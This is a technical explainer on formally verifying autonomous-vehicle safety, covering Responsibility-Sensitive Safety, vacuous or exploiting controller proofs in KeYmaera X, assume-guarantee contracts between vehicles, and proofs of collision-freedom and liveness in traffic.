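| Problem | What has to be proved or disproved |
|---|---|
| Safety | If no situation is dangerous at the start and every car follows the policy, no collision occurs |
| Robust safety | The same holds when the true positions differ slightly from those in the signal |
| Liveness | There is some way for all the cars to follow the policy, whatever the delays |
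| Robust liveness | There is a way to follow it that still complies after any sufficiently small deviation |
| Existence of a responsible party | Every accident has at least one responsible car, even if some cars break the policy |

The liveness problems guard against a policy that nobody can follow. If no trajectory satisfies the policy, T ∩ A is empty and the safety theorem is true whatever the ego vehicle does. Roohi and colleagues acknowledge their definition of liveness is a bare minimum, because a policy under which no car ever moves would pass. They suggest further conditions, for example that every car eventually travels any given distance. They say the full list should be chosen through experience or simulation, not a formal process.

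The fifth problem is the only one in which some cars may drive recklessly. It also requires more than the contrapositive of the safety problem. If no cars collide when all of them comply with the policy, then after any collision *some* car must have broken it at *some* time. The fifth problem requires that one of the two cars that collided broke the policy, and that it did so between its blame time and the impact. In the earlier example, the breach by the driver who swerves around a stationary car satisfies the first condition but not the second.

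Roohi and colleagues misplace the braking limit by making it a condition of the *rear* car's compliance. This also affects the fifth problem, where it makes the rear car responsible for the crash at 8.2 m/s. It doesn't affect the safety problem, in which every car has to follow its policy anyway.

The front car, meanwhile, is not blamed, because Roohi and colleagues set the distance that a car must keep from anyone behind it to minus infinity. If there are no delays, the situation therefore does not count as dangerous for the front car until the moment of impact, so it has no dangerous period in which to break a rule. Moving the braking limit into the front car's policy would not be enough to fix this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by defining danger for the pair of cars, so that it begins for both at the same time.

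### The correction for observation delay

The response time in RSS runs from the start of a dangerous situation to the moment the car brakes. Roohi and colleagues point out that RSS assumes each car knows the others' exact positions and speeds without delay when it decides whether the situation is dangerous. They argue informally that cars using the same distance formula with delayed information will crash even though they all follow the policy. By this argument, the answer to their safety problem is no.

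Using the numbers above, the cars are 56.5 metres apart, the braking limit is 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's information is one second old. The front car begins to brake at 8 m/s². For the first second, the ego vehicle still detects a safe gap and continues at 20 m/s. It then detects the danger, but the policy allows it another second to respond, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s². By then it has travelled 41 metres and needs another 60.5 to stop, for a total of 101.5. The front car stops 81.5 metres from where the ego vehicle started, so the ego vehicle hits it at about 12.6 m/s.

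Both cars complied with the policy throughout, so nobody is responsible for the accident. With these values, the example therefore also appears to give a negative answer to the fifth problem.

Counting the delay as part of the response time, for a total of two seconds, gives a required gap of 91 metres. This works if the information is always exactly one second old and the ego vehicle never accelerates at more than 2 m/s². But the policy limits acceleration only during dangerous periods, and the vehicle could be accelerating much harder before the delayed information shows that it is in danger. Roohi and colleagues leave open whether a safe distance always exists once there are delays, or whether the policy would also have to limit speed and acceleration at other times.

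They make two smaller corrections to the distances and timing. They keep the minimum longitudinal distance at or above a fixed margin, whereas in RSS it can be zero. They also remove the restriction on the rear car's acceleration at the blame time, because the situation is not yet dangerous at that instant and no car can predict the future.

### The correction for stopping

According to Roohi and colleagues, RSS forbids a rear car that has stopped during a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again, and forbids a front car that has stopped from ever slowing down again after it moves off. They consider both rules too restrictive for real traffic and leave them out.

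The first complaint may concern an earlier version of RSS. In the later version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a stopped rear car to stay still only while the situation remains dangerous, and their proof explicitly covers a car that starts moving again.

The replacement policy requires the rear car to keep decelerating at the minimum rate or more for as long as the danger lasts. A stationary car can't do this, because the model does not allow reversing. With the values used here, the required gap between two stationary cars is 1.5 metres, since the rear car might accelerate during its response time. A car that brakes correctly and stops one metre behind another is therefore still in a dangerous situation, and it breaks the policy as written by standing still. Strauss and Mitsch avoid this by explicitly allowing a stopped car to have zero acceleration.

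### What later proofs have settled

Roohi and colleagues intended the problems as a challenge for automatic verification tools. In 2018 they examined nine tools and concluded that none could express the problems. None supported delays in the dynamics or this kind of robustness, and several also required a limit on the cars' driving time or distance.

Four years later, Hasuo still described the existing proofs of RSS rules as mathematical but not mechanised. He recommended theorem provers that accept human guidance, such as KeYmaera X. Strauss and Mitsch's 2023 KeYmaera X proof settles a restricted version of the safety problem, with no lateral movement, additional cars or delayed observations. It does not conflict with the negative answer above, which depends on those delays.

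Their work does not settle the liveness problems. The optimality theorem is formally a liveness property, since it is a claim that a certain kind of run exists, but that run starts with too short a gap and ends in a collision, whereas Roohi and colleagues ask for a run in which everyone follows the policy.

The answer to the fifth problem is yes for two cars in one lane with no delays, provided that each limit is assigned to the driver it is meant to bind. The argument treats the last safe moment as the starting time and applies a safety theorem that KeYmaera X has checked. Concluding from the theorem that a driver is responsible involves trajectories that Strauss and Mitsch's model excludes, so a machine-checked version of the argument would need a model that allows breaches of the limits.

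## Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A safety theorem is trivially true if nothing can satisfy its assumptions, but assumptions can also undermine a proof when the model still has many runs. Selvaraj and colleagues' paper on faulty controllers gives two models in which KeYmaera X certifies a controller that could drive into a parked car. In one model, the obstacle has to move away whenever the car gets too close. In the other, the assumptions alone keep the car safe, so the theorem would hold with any controller or none.

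### How a failed test deletes a run

Both models use the cycle from the stopping example, with the nominal controller's request as a separate step, `aux`:

`init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee`

Here `env` sets the position of the obstacle, as reported by the car's sensors. The car starts at rest, and the guarantee is that it never passes the obstacle's position. As before, at most T seconds pass between the safety controller's decisions.

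The environment step has the form `e := *; ?P`. If the value chosen for e fails the test P, the logic discards the run, along with any crash that would have followed.

Deleting runs is often harmless. For example, the logic builds an if-statement from two tests, one for P and one for its negation. Exactly one of them succeeds in any situation, so the proof still covers every situation. A single test on the environment has no second branch, so the proof does not cover the situations that fail it.

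### The exploiting controller

As in the stopping example, the environment step requires that the obstacle always leave room to brake. Writing d for the distance to the obstacle, v for the car's speed and b for its braking rate, the test is

d ≥ v²/(2b)

This seems reasonable, since it excludes only situations in which braking at b would be too late.

The safety controller contains a mistake. It should accept a request only if the car could accelerate at its maximum rate A until the next decision and still have room to brake. The faulty version omits the braking distance and checks only

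d ≥ vT + AT²/2

This ensures that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, but not that it will be able to stop afterwards.

Selvaraj and colleagues work through a case in which the car is at rest one metre from the obstacle, with T = 1 second, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s²:

1. The obstacle passes the environment's test, because a stationary car needs no braking room.
2. The nominal controller requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s².
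3. The safety controller accepts, because even at 2 m/s² the car would travel only one metre.
4. One second later, the car has travelled 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It has 0.1 metres left and needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres to stop.

Their printed inequality uses a speed of 2 m/s at the last step, which gives 0.67 metres, but the conclusion is the same.

If the obstacle were a parked car, the ego vehicle, braking at 3 m/s², would hit it at about 1.6 m/s. Avoiding the collision would require braking at more than 16 m/s². In the model, however, a stationary obstacle fails the environment's test, and the run is discarded. In every run that continues, the obstacle has jumped at least 44 centimetres further away.

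KeYmaera X accepts the proof with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle". At the start of each cycle, the environment places the obstacle beyond the car's braking distance. If the safety controller accepts the request, the car cannot reach the obstacle within T seconds. If it overrides the request, the car brakes harder than b and stops in the space available. The invariant therefore holds after every cycle, but only because the environment keeps providing the braking distance that the controller should have preserved.

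Selvaraj and colleagues call this an *exploiting* controller. A planner that cuts in because its learned model predicts that other drivers will give way has a similar defect.

### Requiring the controller to cope with a parked car

The modeller rules out exploitation by specifying which moves the environment must always be free to make. Selvaraj and colleagues write these as a relation R(e, e′) between the old and new values of the environment variable. In the example, R contains every move in which the obstacle stays put or moves further away.

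Their first theorem has two conditions, where s is the state of the car and ζ is the invariant. One is the usual inductive step:

ζ(s, e) → [env; aux; ctrl; plant] ζ(s, e)

The other is that the environment can make every move in R whenever the invariant holds:

ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e′) → ⟨env⟩ (e = e′)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run" . If both conditions hold for all values, it follows that

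ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e′) → [aux; ctrl; plant] ζ(s, e′)

The environment's test no longer appears. In words, the controller preserves the invariant after any move in R, without help from deleted runs.

Since R includes staying put, the obstacle must be able to stay put in every state that satisfies the invariant. In the example it can do so only if the car already has room to brake, so the invariant must imply the environment assumption. "The car has not passed the obstacle" does not imply it, because a car 0.1 metres away at 1.8 m/s satisfies that invariant but violates the assumption. The assumption itself, d ≥ v²/(2b), is a suitable invariant. The faulty controller's proof then fails, because the car satisfies this invariant at rest one metre away but violates it a second later.

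The protection depends on which moves the modeller includes in R. If R contained no moves, the second condition would hold trivially and the theorem would not exclude the exploiting controller. The R in the example omits moves towards the car, so even a corrected proof does not cover a pedestrian who steps out within the braking distance.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, discuss the simpler precaution of giving the environment a "skip" option that leaves its variable unchanged without any test. They prove that this has essentially the same effect as having R allow the variable to stay the same. The skip option suits parked cars but not every model. If the variable were the position of a moving front car, leaving it unchanged would mean that the car stopped instantly.

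### The unchallenged controller

The second model has the same faulty safety controller and the same assumption about the obstacle. It adds a design requirement that the nominal controller never request an acceleration that would take the car further than its current braking distance before the next decision.

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s, with the same values of T, A and b. Its braking distance is 24 metres, so the obstacle must be at least that far away. Even at maximum acceleration, the car covers only 13 metres in the next second, so it cannot reach the obstacle in that time whatever the safety controller does. At the start of the next cycle, the environment again places the obstacle at least the braking distance away. The proof would still succeed if the engineers deleted the safety controller, so it establishes nothing about the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues call such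 a controller *unchallenged*.

The added requirement also does not allow the nominal controller to request any forward acceleration when the car is at rest, because its braking distance is then zero. Every run starts with the car at rest, so the car never moves.

A common precaution is to prove that at least one run satisfies the guarantee:

`init → ⟨env; aux; ctrl; plant⟩ guarantee`

This detects assumptions that contradict each other and so delete every run. It does not detect an unchallenged controller, because a run in which the car stays parked for one cycle is enough to satisfy it. The engineers need to find a *bad* run that the safety controller has to prevent. In symbols, some state must satisfy

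ζ ∧ ⟨env; aux; plant⟩ ¬ζ

This means that the invariant holds now but could fail after one cycle without the safety controller. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that proving this directly can be difficult in a large model, and that a failed attempt may not show which component is at fault. Their second theorem divides the task. It is enough to find a state, and an acceleration a₁, for which

ζ(s, e, a₁) ∧ ⟨env; aux⟩ (¬ζ(s, e, a) ∧ ⟨plant⟩ ¬ζ(s, e, a₁))

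In the example, ζ(s, e, a) means that the car would still have room to brake after T seconds at acceleration a. If the car brakes at b, this is the same as having room to brake now. The formula therefore describes a car that has room to brake, a request that would use up that room, and a motion that does not restore it.

The car at rest one metre from the obstacle is such a case in a model without the extra requirement. A request for 1.8 m/s² would leave it without enough room. A correct safety controller would require 1.67 metres before accepting any request, so it would override this one.

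One such case is enough to satisfy the theorem. A model with difficult situations only at walking pace would pass, even if its assumptions excluded all those that occur on a motorway.

### Results for the faulty and corrected models

Selvaraj and colleagues also built a corrected model. It keeps the assumption about the obstacle, drops the extra requirement on the nominal controller, and restores the missing braking distance in the safety controller's check. They then tried to prove each model safe with different invariants, with and without the additional conditions:

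| Model | Invariant | Additional condition | Does the proof succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | The obstacle makes room |
| Exploiting | Has not passed the obstacle | The obstacle may stay put | No | The invariant is too weak |
| Exploiting | Has room to brake | The obstacle may stay put | No | The controller does not preserve the room |
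| Unchallenged | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | The assumptions keep the car safe |
| Unchallenged | Has not passed the obstacle | The controller must be needed | No | The invariant survives without the controller |
| Corrected | Has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes | The controller is correct, but this proof does not show it |
| Corrected | Has not passed the obstacle | Both | No | The invariant is too weak |
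| Corrected | Has room to brake | Both | Yes | The controller preserves the room |

With the weak invariant and no additional condition, all three models pass. An engineer who saw only those proofs could not tell the correct controller from the faulty ones. The additional conditions separate them, but the correct controller also fails these conditions until the engineer finds a strong enough invariant.

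Control theory can help engineers find an invariant. A *control invariant set* is a set of states that the system can stay in forever, given the right control inputs. The 2024 paper shows that the braking-room invariant describes the largest such set for this car. Exact formulas for these sets also exist for some more complex systems, so engineers may be able to calculate a candidate instead of guessing.

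The researchers also applied both theorems to an existing model of the European Train Control System, in which a radio controller tells each train how far it may travel and how fast it may be going beyond that point. The model passed both checks. Its assumption about the controller restricts each new limit relative to the previous one, regardless of the train's current speed. The controller may therefore always leave the limit unchanged, and a train that approaches the limit too fast cannot force the controller to extend it.

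### Checks for vacuous proofs

A proof is *vacuous* when it succeeds because its assumptions exclude every case that could have failed. The term has a related meaning in model checking, where a program automatically searches a model's possible behaviours. There, a model satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces efficient detection of vacuity to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001, which Kupferman and Vardi formalised in 2003.

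*LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". This is true of any system in which nobody ever makes a request. To detect this, the checker replaces the part about grants with "false", which turns the formula into "no request ever occurs". If the model satisfies the new formula, the original was true whether or not the system ever grants anything.

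Checks for vacuous proofs can take little effort and can find real cases. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) reports a check of 207 properties of industrial control programs, which found two to be vacuous. One concerned a fault signal that the program never reached, and the other a second pump that never ran.

Deleting the safety controller applies the same idea to a component instead of a formula. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a broader version for designs and code written by language models. The tool makes many small changes to the design and checks whether any required property then fails. If every property still holds after a change, the proofs do not constrain the behaviour that changed.

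Shashank's tool also looks for *blocking states*, reachable states where no environment input satisfies the assumption. A blocking state shows that the assumption restricts the system as well as its environment. In tests on four hardware designs, verification that relied on assertions written by language models certified 23 per cent of the requirements that the designs violated, while the full set of checks certified none.

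The search for blocking states would nevertheless miss the exploiting controller. When the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, the environment still has a legal move, which is to put the obstacle further away. The state becomes blocking only if the modeller adds that parked cars cannot jump. R supplies this information, and no automatic check can recover it from a model that lacks it.

A model can also be too narrow without being vacuous or blocking anything. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model prepares a device driver for analysis and limits one input to values from 0 to 16. The range is plausible in normal use, but an attacker can trigger a bug by supplying negative values. The analyser correctly reports that the bug cannot occur within the range. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a proof that covered only one sequence of calls to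 a software library and therefore missed an error that appears when a program reads repeatedly from the same source.

In both cases, researchers can compare the restricted model with the original software. Other drivers have no source code to compare with, and an assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² passes every check in this section even if real cars brake at 10 m/s².

### Whether rules for others avoid these errors

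A policy-constraint encoding keeps the run in which the parked car stays put and classifies it as a breach of the rule that obstacles must leave room to brake, so engineers can inspect the run. But the theorem still certifies the faulty controller, because it requires only that every run either avoid a collision or contain a breach.

Requiring the breach to come before the collision does not help either. In the worked example, the parked car breaks the rule after one second by failing to move, and the ego vehicle hits it about 0.06 seconds later. The parked car is therefore to blame if breaking the rule determines responsibility.

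The same problem arises in *reactive synthesis*, in which a program constructs a controller from a formula such as "assumption implies guarantee". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare it to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

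*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a six-cell maze. The ego robot must keep visiting two corners, assuming that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. An existing tool produced a controller in which the ego robot waits for the other robot to leave one of its target corners, moves in and stays there forever. The other robot can then no longer satisfy the assumption. The formula requires the ego robot to visit its corners only if the assumption holds, so it is true even though the ego robot no longer visits them.

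Majumdar and colleagues also require that, after any finite history, the other robot still have some way to satisfy its assumption. Their algorithm finds controllers that meet this requirement, and its computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as the usual method's.

They also show that no condition on individual trajectories can express the requirement. A trajectory in which the other robot never reaches its corner looks the same whether the ego robot blocked it or the other robot never tried. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what else the other robot could have done. The set-inclusion theorems for the braking limit concern only properties of individual trajectories, so they cannot distinguish the two cases in either encoding.

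One way to avoid the problem is to use only assumptions that other agents can satisfy whatever the ego agent does. Bloem and colleagues describe how to check this by swapping the roles and testing whether the environment has a strategy that fulfils the assumption against every possible system. They consider the condition rather strong. A fixed limit on the front car's braking meets it, because the driver can always brake more gently.

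A rule that the car behind must always keep a minimum gap fails, because the ego vehicle can cut in and make the other driver violate it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety largely avoids this problem, because the driver behind can still comply after a cut-in by braking at the required rate.

The role-swapping check also depends on what other agents can do in the model. For example, the rule that obstacles must leave braking room passes the check if obstacles can jump, but fails if they are parked cars.

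Engineers can also examine a complete specification for forced breaches. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) adds such a check to a tool that generates controllers for robots. The check replaces the robot's goals with a single goal it can never achieve, then tests whether the robot can still satisfy the formula, which is possible only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. If the robot can do this, the tool reports which assumptions are responsible and, where available, a state from which the robot can force the breach.

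In the parked-car example, the engineers could fix the problem by making the assumption independent of the ego vehicle's speed, as in the train model. They could require that the ego vehicle have room to brake at the start and that the obstacle never move toward it. A parked car stays still, so the assumption still holds when the ego vehicle hits it, and the faulty controller's proof fails in either encoding.

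## Contracts that bind every agent

In the car-following example, the ego vehicle's engineers assume that the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s², but nobody is required to ensure this. If the front car's maker proves that its car never brakes harder, the ego vehicle's proof can rely on that result instead of an unverified assumption. If every maker does the same, engineers can try to prove that no cars on the road collide. This is difficult because each maker's proof may itself depend on assumptions about the other cars.

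### How contracts fit together

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours that an agent assumes of the others, and G is the set of behaviours that it keeps to as long as the others stay within A. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call a group of agents *compatible* if each agent's guarantees fall within what all the others assume:

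Gⱼ ⊆ Aᵢ for every two different agents i and j.

A car that guarantees to brake at no more than 8 m/s² is compatible with a follower that assumes a limit of 10, but not with one that assumes a limit of 6.

A contract (A′, G′) *refines* (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. The agent then tolerates at least as much from others and allows itself no more. Suppose the standard contract sets both braking limits at 8 m/s². A car's contract refines it if the car keeps a longer gap, so that it can cope with others braking at 10 m/s², and never brakes harder than 7 m/s² itself. This car can replace a standard one in any compatible group, and the group stays compatible.

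### How induction breaks the circle

Compatibility does not prove that anyone keeps a guarantee, because each guarantee is conditional. Suppose cars A and B travel side by side on a two-lane road. Each keeps to its own lane provided that the other does, and may swerve if the other comes across. Writing a for "A keeps to its lane" and b for "B keeps to its lane", the contracts are

b → a and a → b.

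Both statements are true if both cars keep to their lanes. They are also true if both cars leave their lanes, because then neither condition holds. The contracts therefore do not exclude a crash.

Adding time to the contracts solves the problem. Each car's contract now guarantees that it will be in its lane at step k + 1 if the other car has been in its lane at every step up to k. Both cars start in their lanes. If either left, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both cars would have been in their lanes at every earlier step, so the contracts would guarantee that both are in their lanes at this step too, which is a contradiction.

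This argument can fail in several ways. If car A is already across the line at the start, car B has no obligation to stay in its lane. If each guarantee depends on what the other car does at the same step, there is no earlier step to rely on, and both cars may swerve together. The argument also works only if every breach happens at a definite step. If two drivers at a narrow bridge each guarantee to cross eventually once the other has crossed, both may wait forever without either breaking its guarantee at any particular step.

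In continuous time, there may be no first moment of breach. Both cars could be in their lanes at time zero and outside them at every later instant. One remedy is to require each guarantee to outlast its assumption by a fixed time, however short. Without a fixed minimum, successive extensions could last half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the argument would never establish the guarantees beyond one second.

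In *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023) prove general results about such networks in continuous time. A weak form of contract satisfaction is enough if the physical influences between agents form no cycle, but cycles require a stricter condition called uniform strong satisfaction.

Cars following one another in a single lane don't create this kind of cycle, because the front car can keep to its braking limit whatever the rear car does. Lane changes and junctions are harder because each driver may depend on the other.

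### Contracts that rank goals

Phan-Minh and colleagues write contracts that specify a car's priorities instead of its movements. Each car has a ranking of goals, for example safety first, then avoiding deadlock, then obeying the law. It chooses the action that satisfies the best combination, comparing the highest-ranked goals first. With this ranking, a car may break a traffic law to get out of a deadlock if it can do so safely.

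Each car guarantees to follow one particular ranking. It assumes much less about others, because human drivers have many different priorities and do not always obey the law. The proposed axioms are:

- Other agents will not act so that a collision becomes inevitable.
- They will often follow traffic laws, but not always.
- The car itself will take no action that makes a collision inevitable.
- It will follow traffic laws unless doing so leads to an inevitable collision.
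- It may break the law if that can safely end a deadlock.

An action is *blameworthy* if an agent violates its own guarantee, thereby breaks another agent's assumption, and so causes an unwanted outcome.

The paper's theorems concern which rankings give a car a single consistent way to compare its options. They do not establish that compatible cars avoid collisions, and in two of the paper's examples the cars could crash. In one, debris blocks a car's lane. The driver can wait or pass on the other side of the road, while an oncoming car can hold its speed or accelerate. Passing is safe if the oncoming car holds its speed, and accelerating is safe if the first car waits. Both combinations are Nash equilibria, meaning neither car would do better by changing its choice alone. If the first car passes while the other accelerates, they crash, even though both rank safety first and know each other's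 rankings. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the cars could communicate, follow a convention or choose the less risky action.

In the other example, two cars approach a yellow light and disagree about how long it will last. One slows down, the other drives on, and they collide. The framework assumes that each car has an "oracle" that predicts which goals an action will satisfy, and here one oracle is wrong. Shared priorities are therefore not enough to prevent collisions, because the cars also need to agree on the facts and on who goes first.

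### Proofs that nobody collides

Contracts that restrict motion directly can support stronger theorems. *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff) gives a computer-checked proof that cars do not collide if they all follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). This result is a version of the RSS "utopia" theorem, proved in Isabelle/HOL using a formal language for interacting processes. In each cycle, a process called the demon chooses a time interval, and each car chooses any acceleration that RSS permits. The demon can choose arbitrarily short intervals, so the proof also covers the moments between decisions.

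The proof makes five assumptions:

- Sensors are perfect.
- Each car holds its chosen acceleration throughout the interval, and no other force affects it.
- No car mistakes one road user for another.
- Everyone follows the same driving strategy.
- Everyone stays in lane.

For two cars in one lane, the invariant compares their stopping points and is essentially the one Strauss and Mitsch used. Proving that each cycle preserves it took 700 lines. A second induction extended the result to any number of cars in about 100 more lines. The researchers also proved the lateral version that Strauss and Mitsch had left for future work, which required 64 case distinctions. The paper describes a safe start as one in which no two cars have the same position, but the proof needs the invariant, which is a stronger condition, to hold at the start.

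Crisafulli and colleagues also found errors in the original RSS proof, although the theorem itself still holds. They say the proof infers that no collision occurs during an interval if the front car is ahead at both ends of it and the rear car is braking. Suppose the rear car is 10 metres behind at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car accelerates from rest at 8 m/s². After two seconds the front car is 2 metres ahead, but between about 0.7 and 1.8 seconds the equations put the rear car in front. RSS forbids this starting position, but a valid proof has to use that fact.

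The proof covers every acceleration that RSS permits, so it also covers any stricter driving strategy. In the paper's terms, one strategy refines another if the second can produce every history that the first can. The paper also proposes RSS+, a less strict strategy that calculates the safe distance from the rear car's actual acceleration instead of the maximum. RSS+ permits some driving that RSS forbids, so it needed its own proof. For two cars at 110 km/h, with the rear car holding its speed, RSS+ reduces the required distance from 90 to 69 metres if the response time is one second, but only from 40 to 39 metres if it is 0.03 seconds.

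In *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, Hilscher, Linker and colleagues prove safety for any number of cars on a multi-lane motorway. Their logic describes which stretches of road the cars occupy and leaves out the equations of motion. Each car *reserves* a stretch of its lane that includes its braking distance. Before changing lanes, it *claims* a stretch of the next lane, much as a driver signals. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws its claim. Otherwise, it may turn the claim into a reservation and move over.

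The safety property is that no two reservations overlap, and the proof is by induction over events:

1. The reservations are separate at the start, by assumption.
2. Each car has a distance controller that keeps them separate as cars move and change their acceleration. This is also an assumption.
3. Making or withdrawing a claim changes no reservation, and giving up a reservation cannot create an overlap.
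4. Turning a claim into a reservation could create one, but the lane-change controller has just checked that the claimed space is free.

Each step compares only two cars, so the number of cars on the road doesn't matter.

The second assumption leaves car-following entirely to another proof, and a controller that keeps only the RSS distance would not satisfy it. If reservations may not overlap, the rear car must be able to stop before the place where the front car is *now*, whereas RSS also counts the distance that the front car will cover while braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Ignoring response time, the reservation is 50 metres long, while the RSS invariant requires a gap of only 25 metres. With the longer gap, the rear car needs no assumption about how hard the front car brakes.

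Assuming that cars can detect one another's reservations is also unrealistic, so Hilscher and colleagues give a second version in which a car knows only the physical size of the others. A car that wants to change lanes broadcasts a request, and a car behind it in the target lane can agree to help if there is free space between its own reservation and the claim. The helper must not be changing lanes itself, and it refuses other cars' requests to enter the gap. If nobody replies in time, the first car moves over only if it detects no potential helper and no overlap. This is safe only if it can see at least as far as the braking distance of the fastest car with the weakest brakes.

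### Allocating space from outside the cars

A central coordinator can replace these negotiations. In Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a program called the Runtime tells each vehicle how much free road it has ahead on its route. Write f for the length of this free space, v for the vehicle's speed and B(v) for its braking distance. The two kinds of contract are:

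| Party | Assumes at the start of a cycle | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | It can brake within its free space: B(v) ≤ f | It moves a distance δ and can still brake within the space: δ + B(v′) ≤ f, where v′ is its new speed |
| Runtime | Every vehicle has stayed within its space, and the remaining spaces do not cross | Every vehicle gets at least the unused part of its old space, f − δ, and the new spaces do not cross |

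The vehicle depends on the Runtime not to take back space the vehicle may need for braking, and the Runtime depends on the vehicle to stay in its space. Because they act in turn, induction over cycles avoids circular reasoning.

Vehicles can use any controller that satisfies the contract. In one example, a vehicle makes a decision every second and can accelerate at 2.5 m/s² or brake at 3.4 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 14.7 metres to stop. It must brake if it has less than 24.7 metres of free space, because at constant speed it would travel 10 metres before the next decision. With at least 24.7 metres it may hold its speed, and with at least 34.2 metres it may accelerate.

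Bozga and Sifakis also show how to derive limits on the free spaces from formal traffic rules. At an all-way stop, for example, a vehicle must stay stopped until every vehicle that has waited longer has gone. Vehicles don't have to negotiate, but they all depend on the Runtime having correct positions and a working connection to every vehicle.

### Proving that everyone arrives

Cars that all stay parked never collide, so engineers also want a *liveness* guarantee, which here means that everyone eventually reaches their destination. Bozga and Sifakis prove the weaker property that some vehicle is always moving, provided the Runtime always finds enough space for at least one vehicle when all have stopped. This still allows one vehicle to wait forever while others drive past.

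*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves both safety and arrival for cars that coordinate without a central program. The cars move between points on a grid in discrete time steps. Each car's backup plan is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. A car may take an action only if the action causes no collision and leaves *every* car's backup plan safe. Therefore, if all backup plans are safe at the start of a step, they are also safe at the end, which is the invariant.

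Cars further ahead on the same road choose first. When a lane change conflicts with what another car intends, the two cars compare how many steps each has gone without making progress. The car with the higher count wins, and identity numbers break ties. A car's count rises as it keeps losing, so it eventually wins.

The safety theorem requires all cars to follow the protocol, move as the model describes and share their intentions without communication errors. Traffic lights must control every junction, roads may have at most two lanes in each direction, and no obstacles may lie on the carriageway. The liveness theorem also requires sparse traffic:

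N < M − 1

Here N is the number of cars in the whole network and M is the number of grid points in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. Without such a limit, cars could fill a loop and each wait forever for the one ahead. If the smallest loop has 40 points, the theorem covers at most 38 cars, however large the network is.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is conservative. They ran 100 simulations on each of three maps, with more cars than the limit allows, and found no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 time steps, an average of 77 per cent of cars had reached their destinations on the straight road, 36 per cent on the small city grid and 43 per cent on the large one. New cars could enter throughout, so the rest were not necessarily stuck, but a run of 250 steps cannot show that every car would eventually arrive.

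### Road users who have agreed to nothing

The main objection to these proofs is that real roads also carry human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who aren't bound by the contracts. The proofs assume that everyone complies, so they establish nothing about traffic in which one person doesn't. In Bozga and Sifakis's system, the Runtime's contract assumes that *every* vehicle has stayed within its space. As written, if one car leaves its space, the Runtime's guarantee no longer holds for any of the others, however far away they are.

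Phan-Minh and colleagues try to accommodate people by assuming less about them, but their axioms still require that nobody make a collision inevitable. A driver who means to put safety first may still make one inevitable while looking at a phone. The proofs that nobody collides are more useful on a closed site where one operator controls every vehicle and keeps people out.

In mixed traffic, failures can also spread between compliant cars. Suppose a human driver cuts in and stops, and a compliant car hits the stopped vehicle and halts more abruptly than any braking limit allows. A compliant follower that started at the minimum RSS distance may then hit that car too. If both compliant cars were initially travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower was guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s² but assumed the car ahead would brake at no more than 8 m/s², the second impact could occur at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).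 The follower could have stopped in time if it had kept its full stopping distance, including the distance travelled during its response time.

Some safety guarantees for a single car still hold because they require less of other vehicles. Jeon and Mitra, in *Egocentric abstractions for modeling and safety verification of distributed cyber-physical systems*, model a motorway from the ego vehicle's point of view, tracking at most five neighbours however many cars are on the road. When the gap becomes too short, the ego vehicle has up to ρ seconds to react. The invariant is that after t of those seconds, the gap is still safe for a response time of ρ − t. Once the vehicle is braking, the gap is safe for a response time of zero. The ego vehicle therefore never hits the car in front.

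The neighbours must keep to the model's braking limit, leave a safe gap when they change lanes and avoid hitting the ego vehicle from behind, but they do not have to follow RSS among themselves. Jeon and Mitra also treat lane changes as instantaneous. These conditions are far weaker than requiring every vehicle to follow RSS, but a single unsafe cut-in by a human driver would violate them.

Guarantees for one compliant car differ in how much they require of everyone else:

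| Guarantee for one car | What others must still do |
|---|---|
| It does not hit the car in front while using RSS distances | The front car keeps to its braking limit and does not reverse, and anyone who cuts in leaves a safe gap |
| It can stop within a reserved stretch of clear road | Nobody enters the stretch |
| It is not moving when a collision occurs | Obstacles keep to a maximum speed |
| It obeys its own driving rules | Nothing, if the rules apply unconditionally |

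The last guarantee depends on how the engineers write the contract. If it requires a car to behave well only while others do, a pedestrian who steps out illegally releases the car from every duty, including braking. RSS avoids this by requiring the car to respond to danger no matter who caused it.

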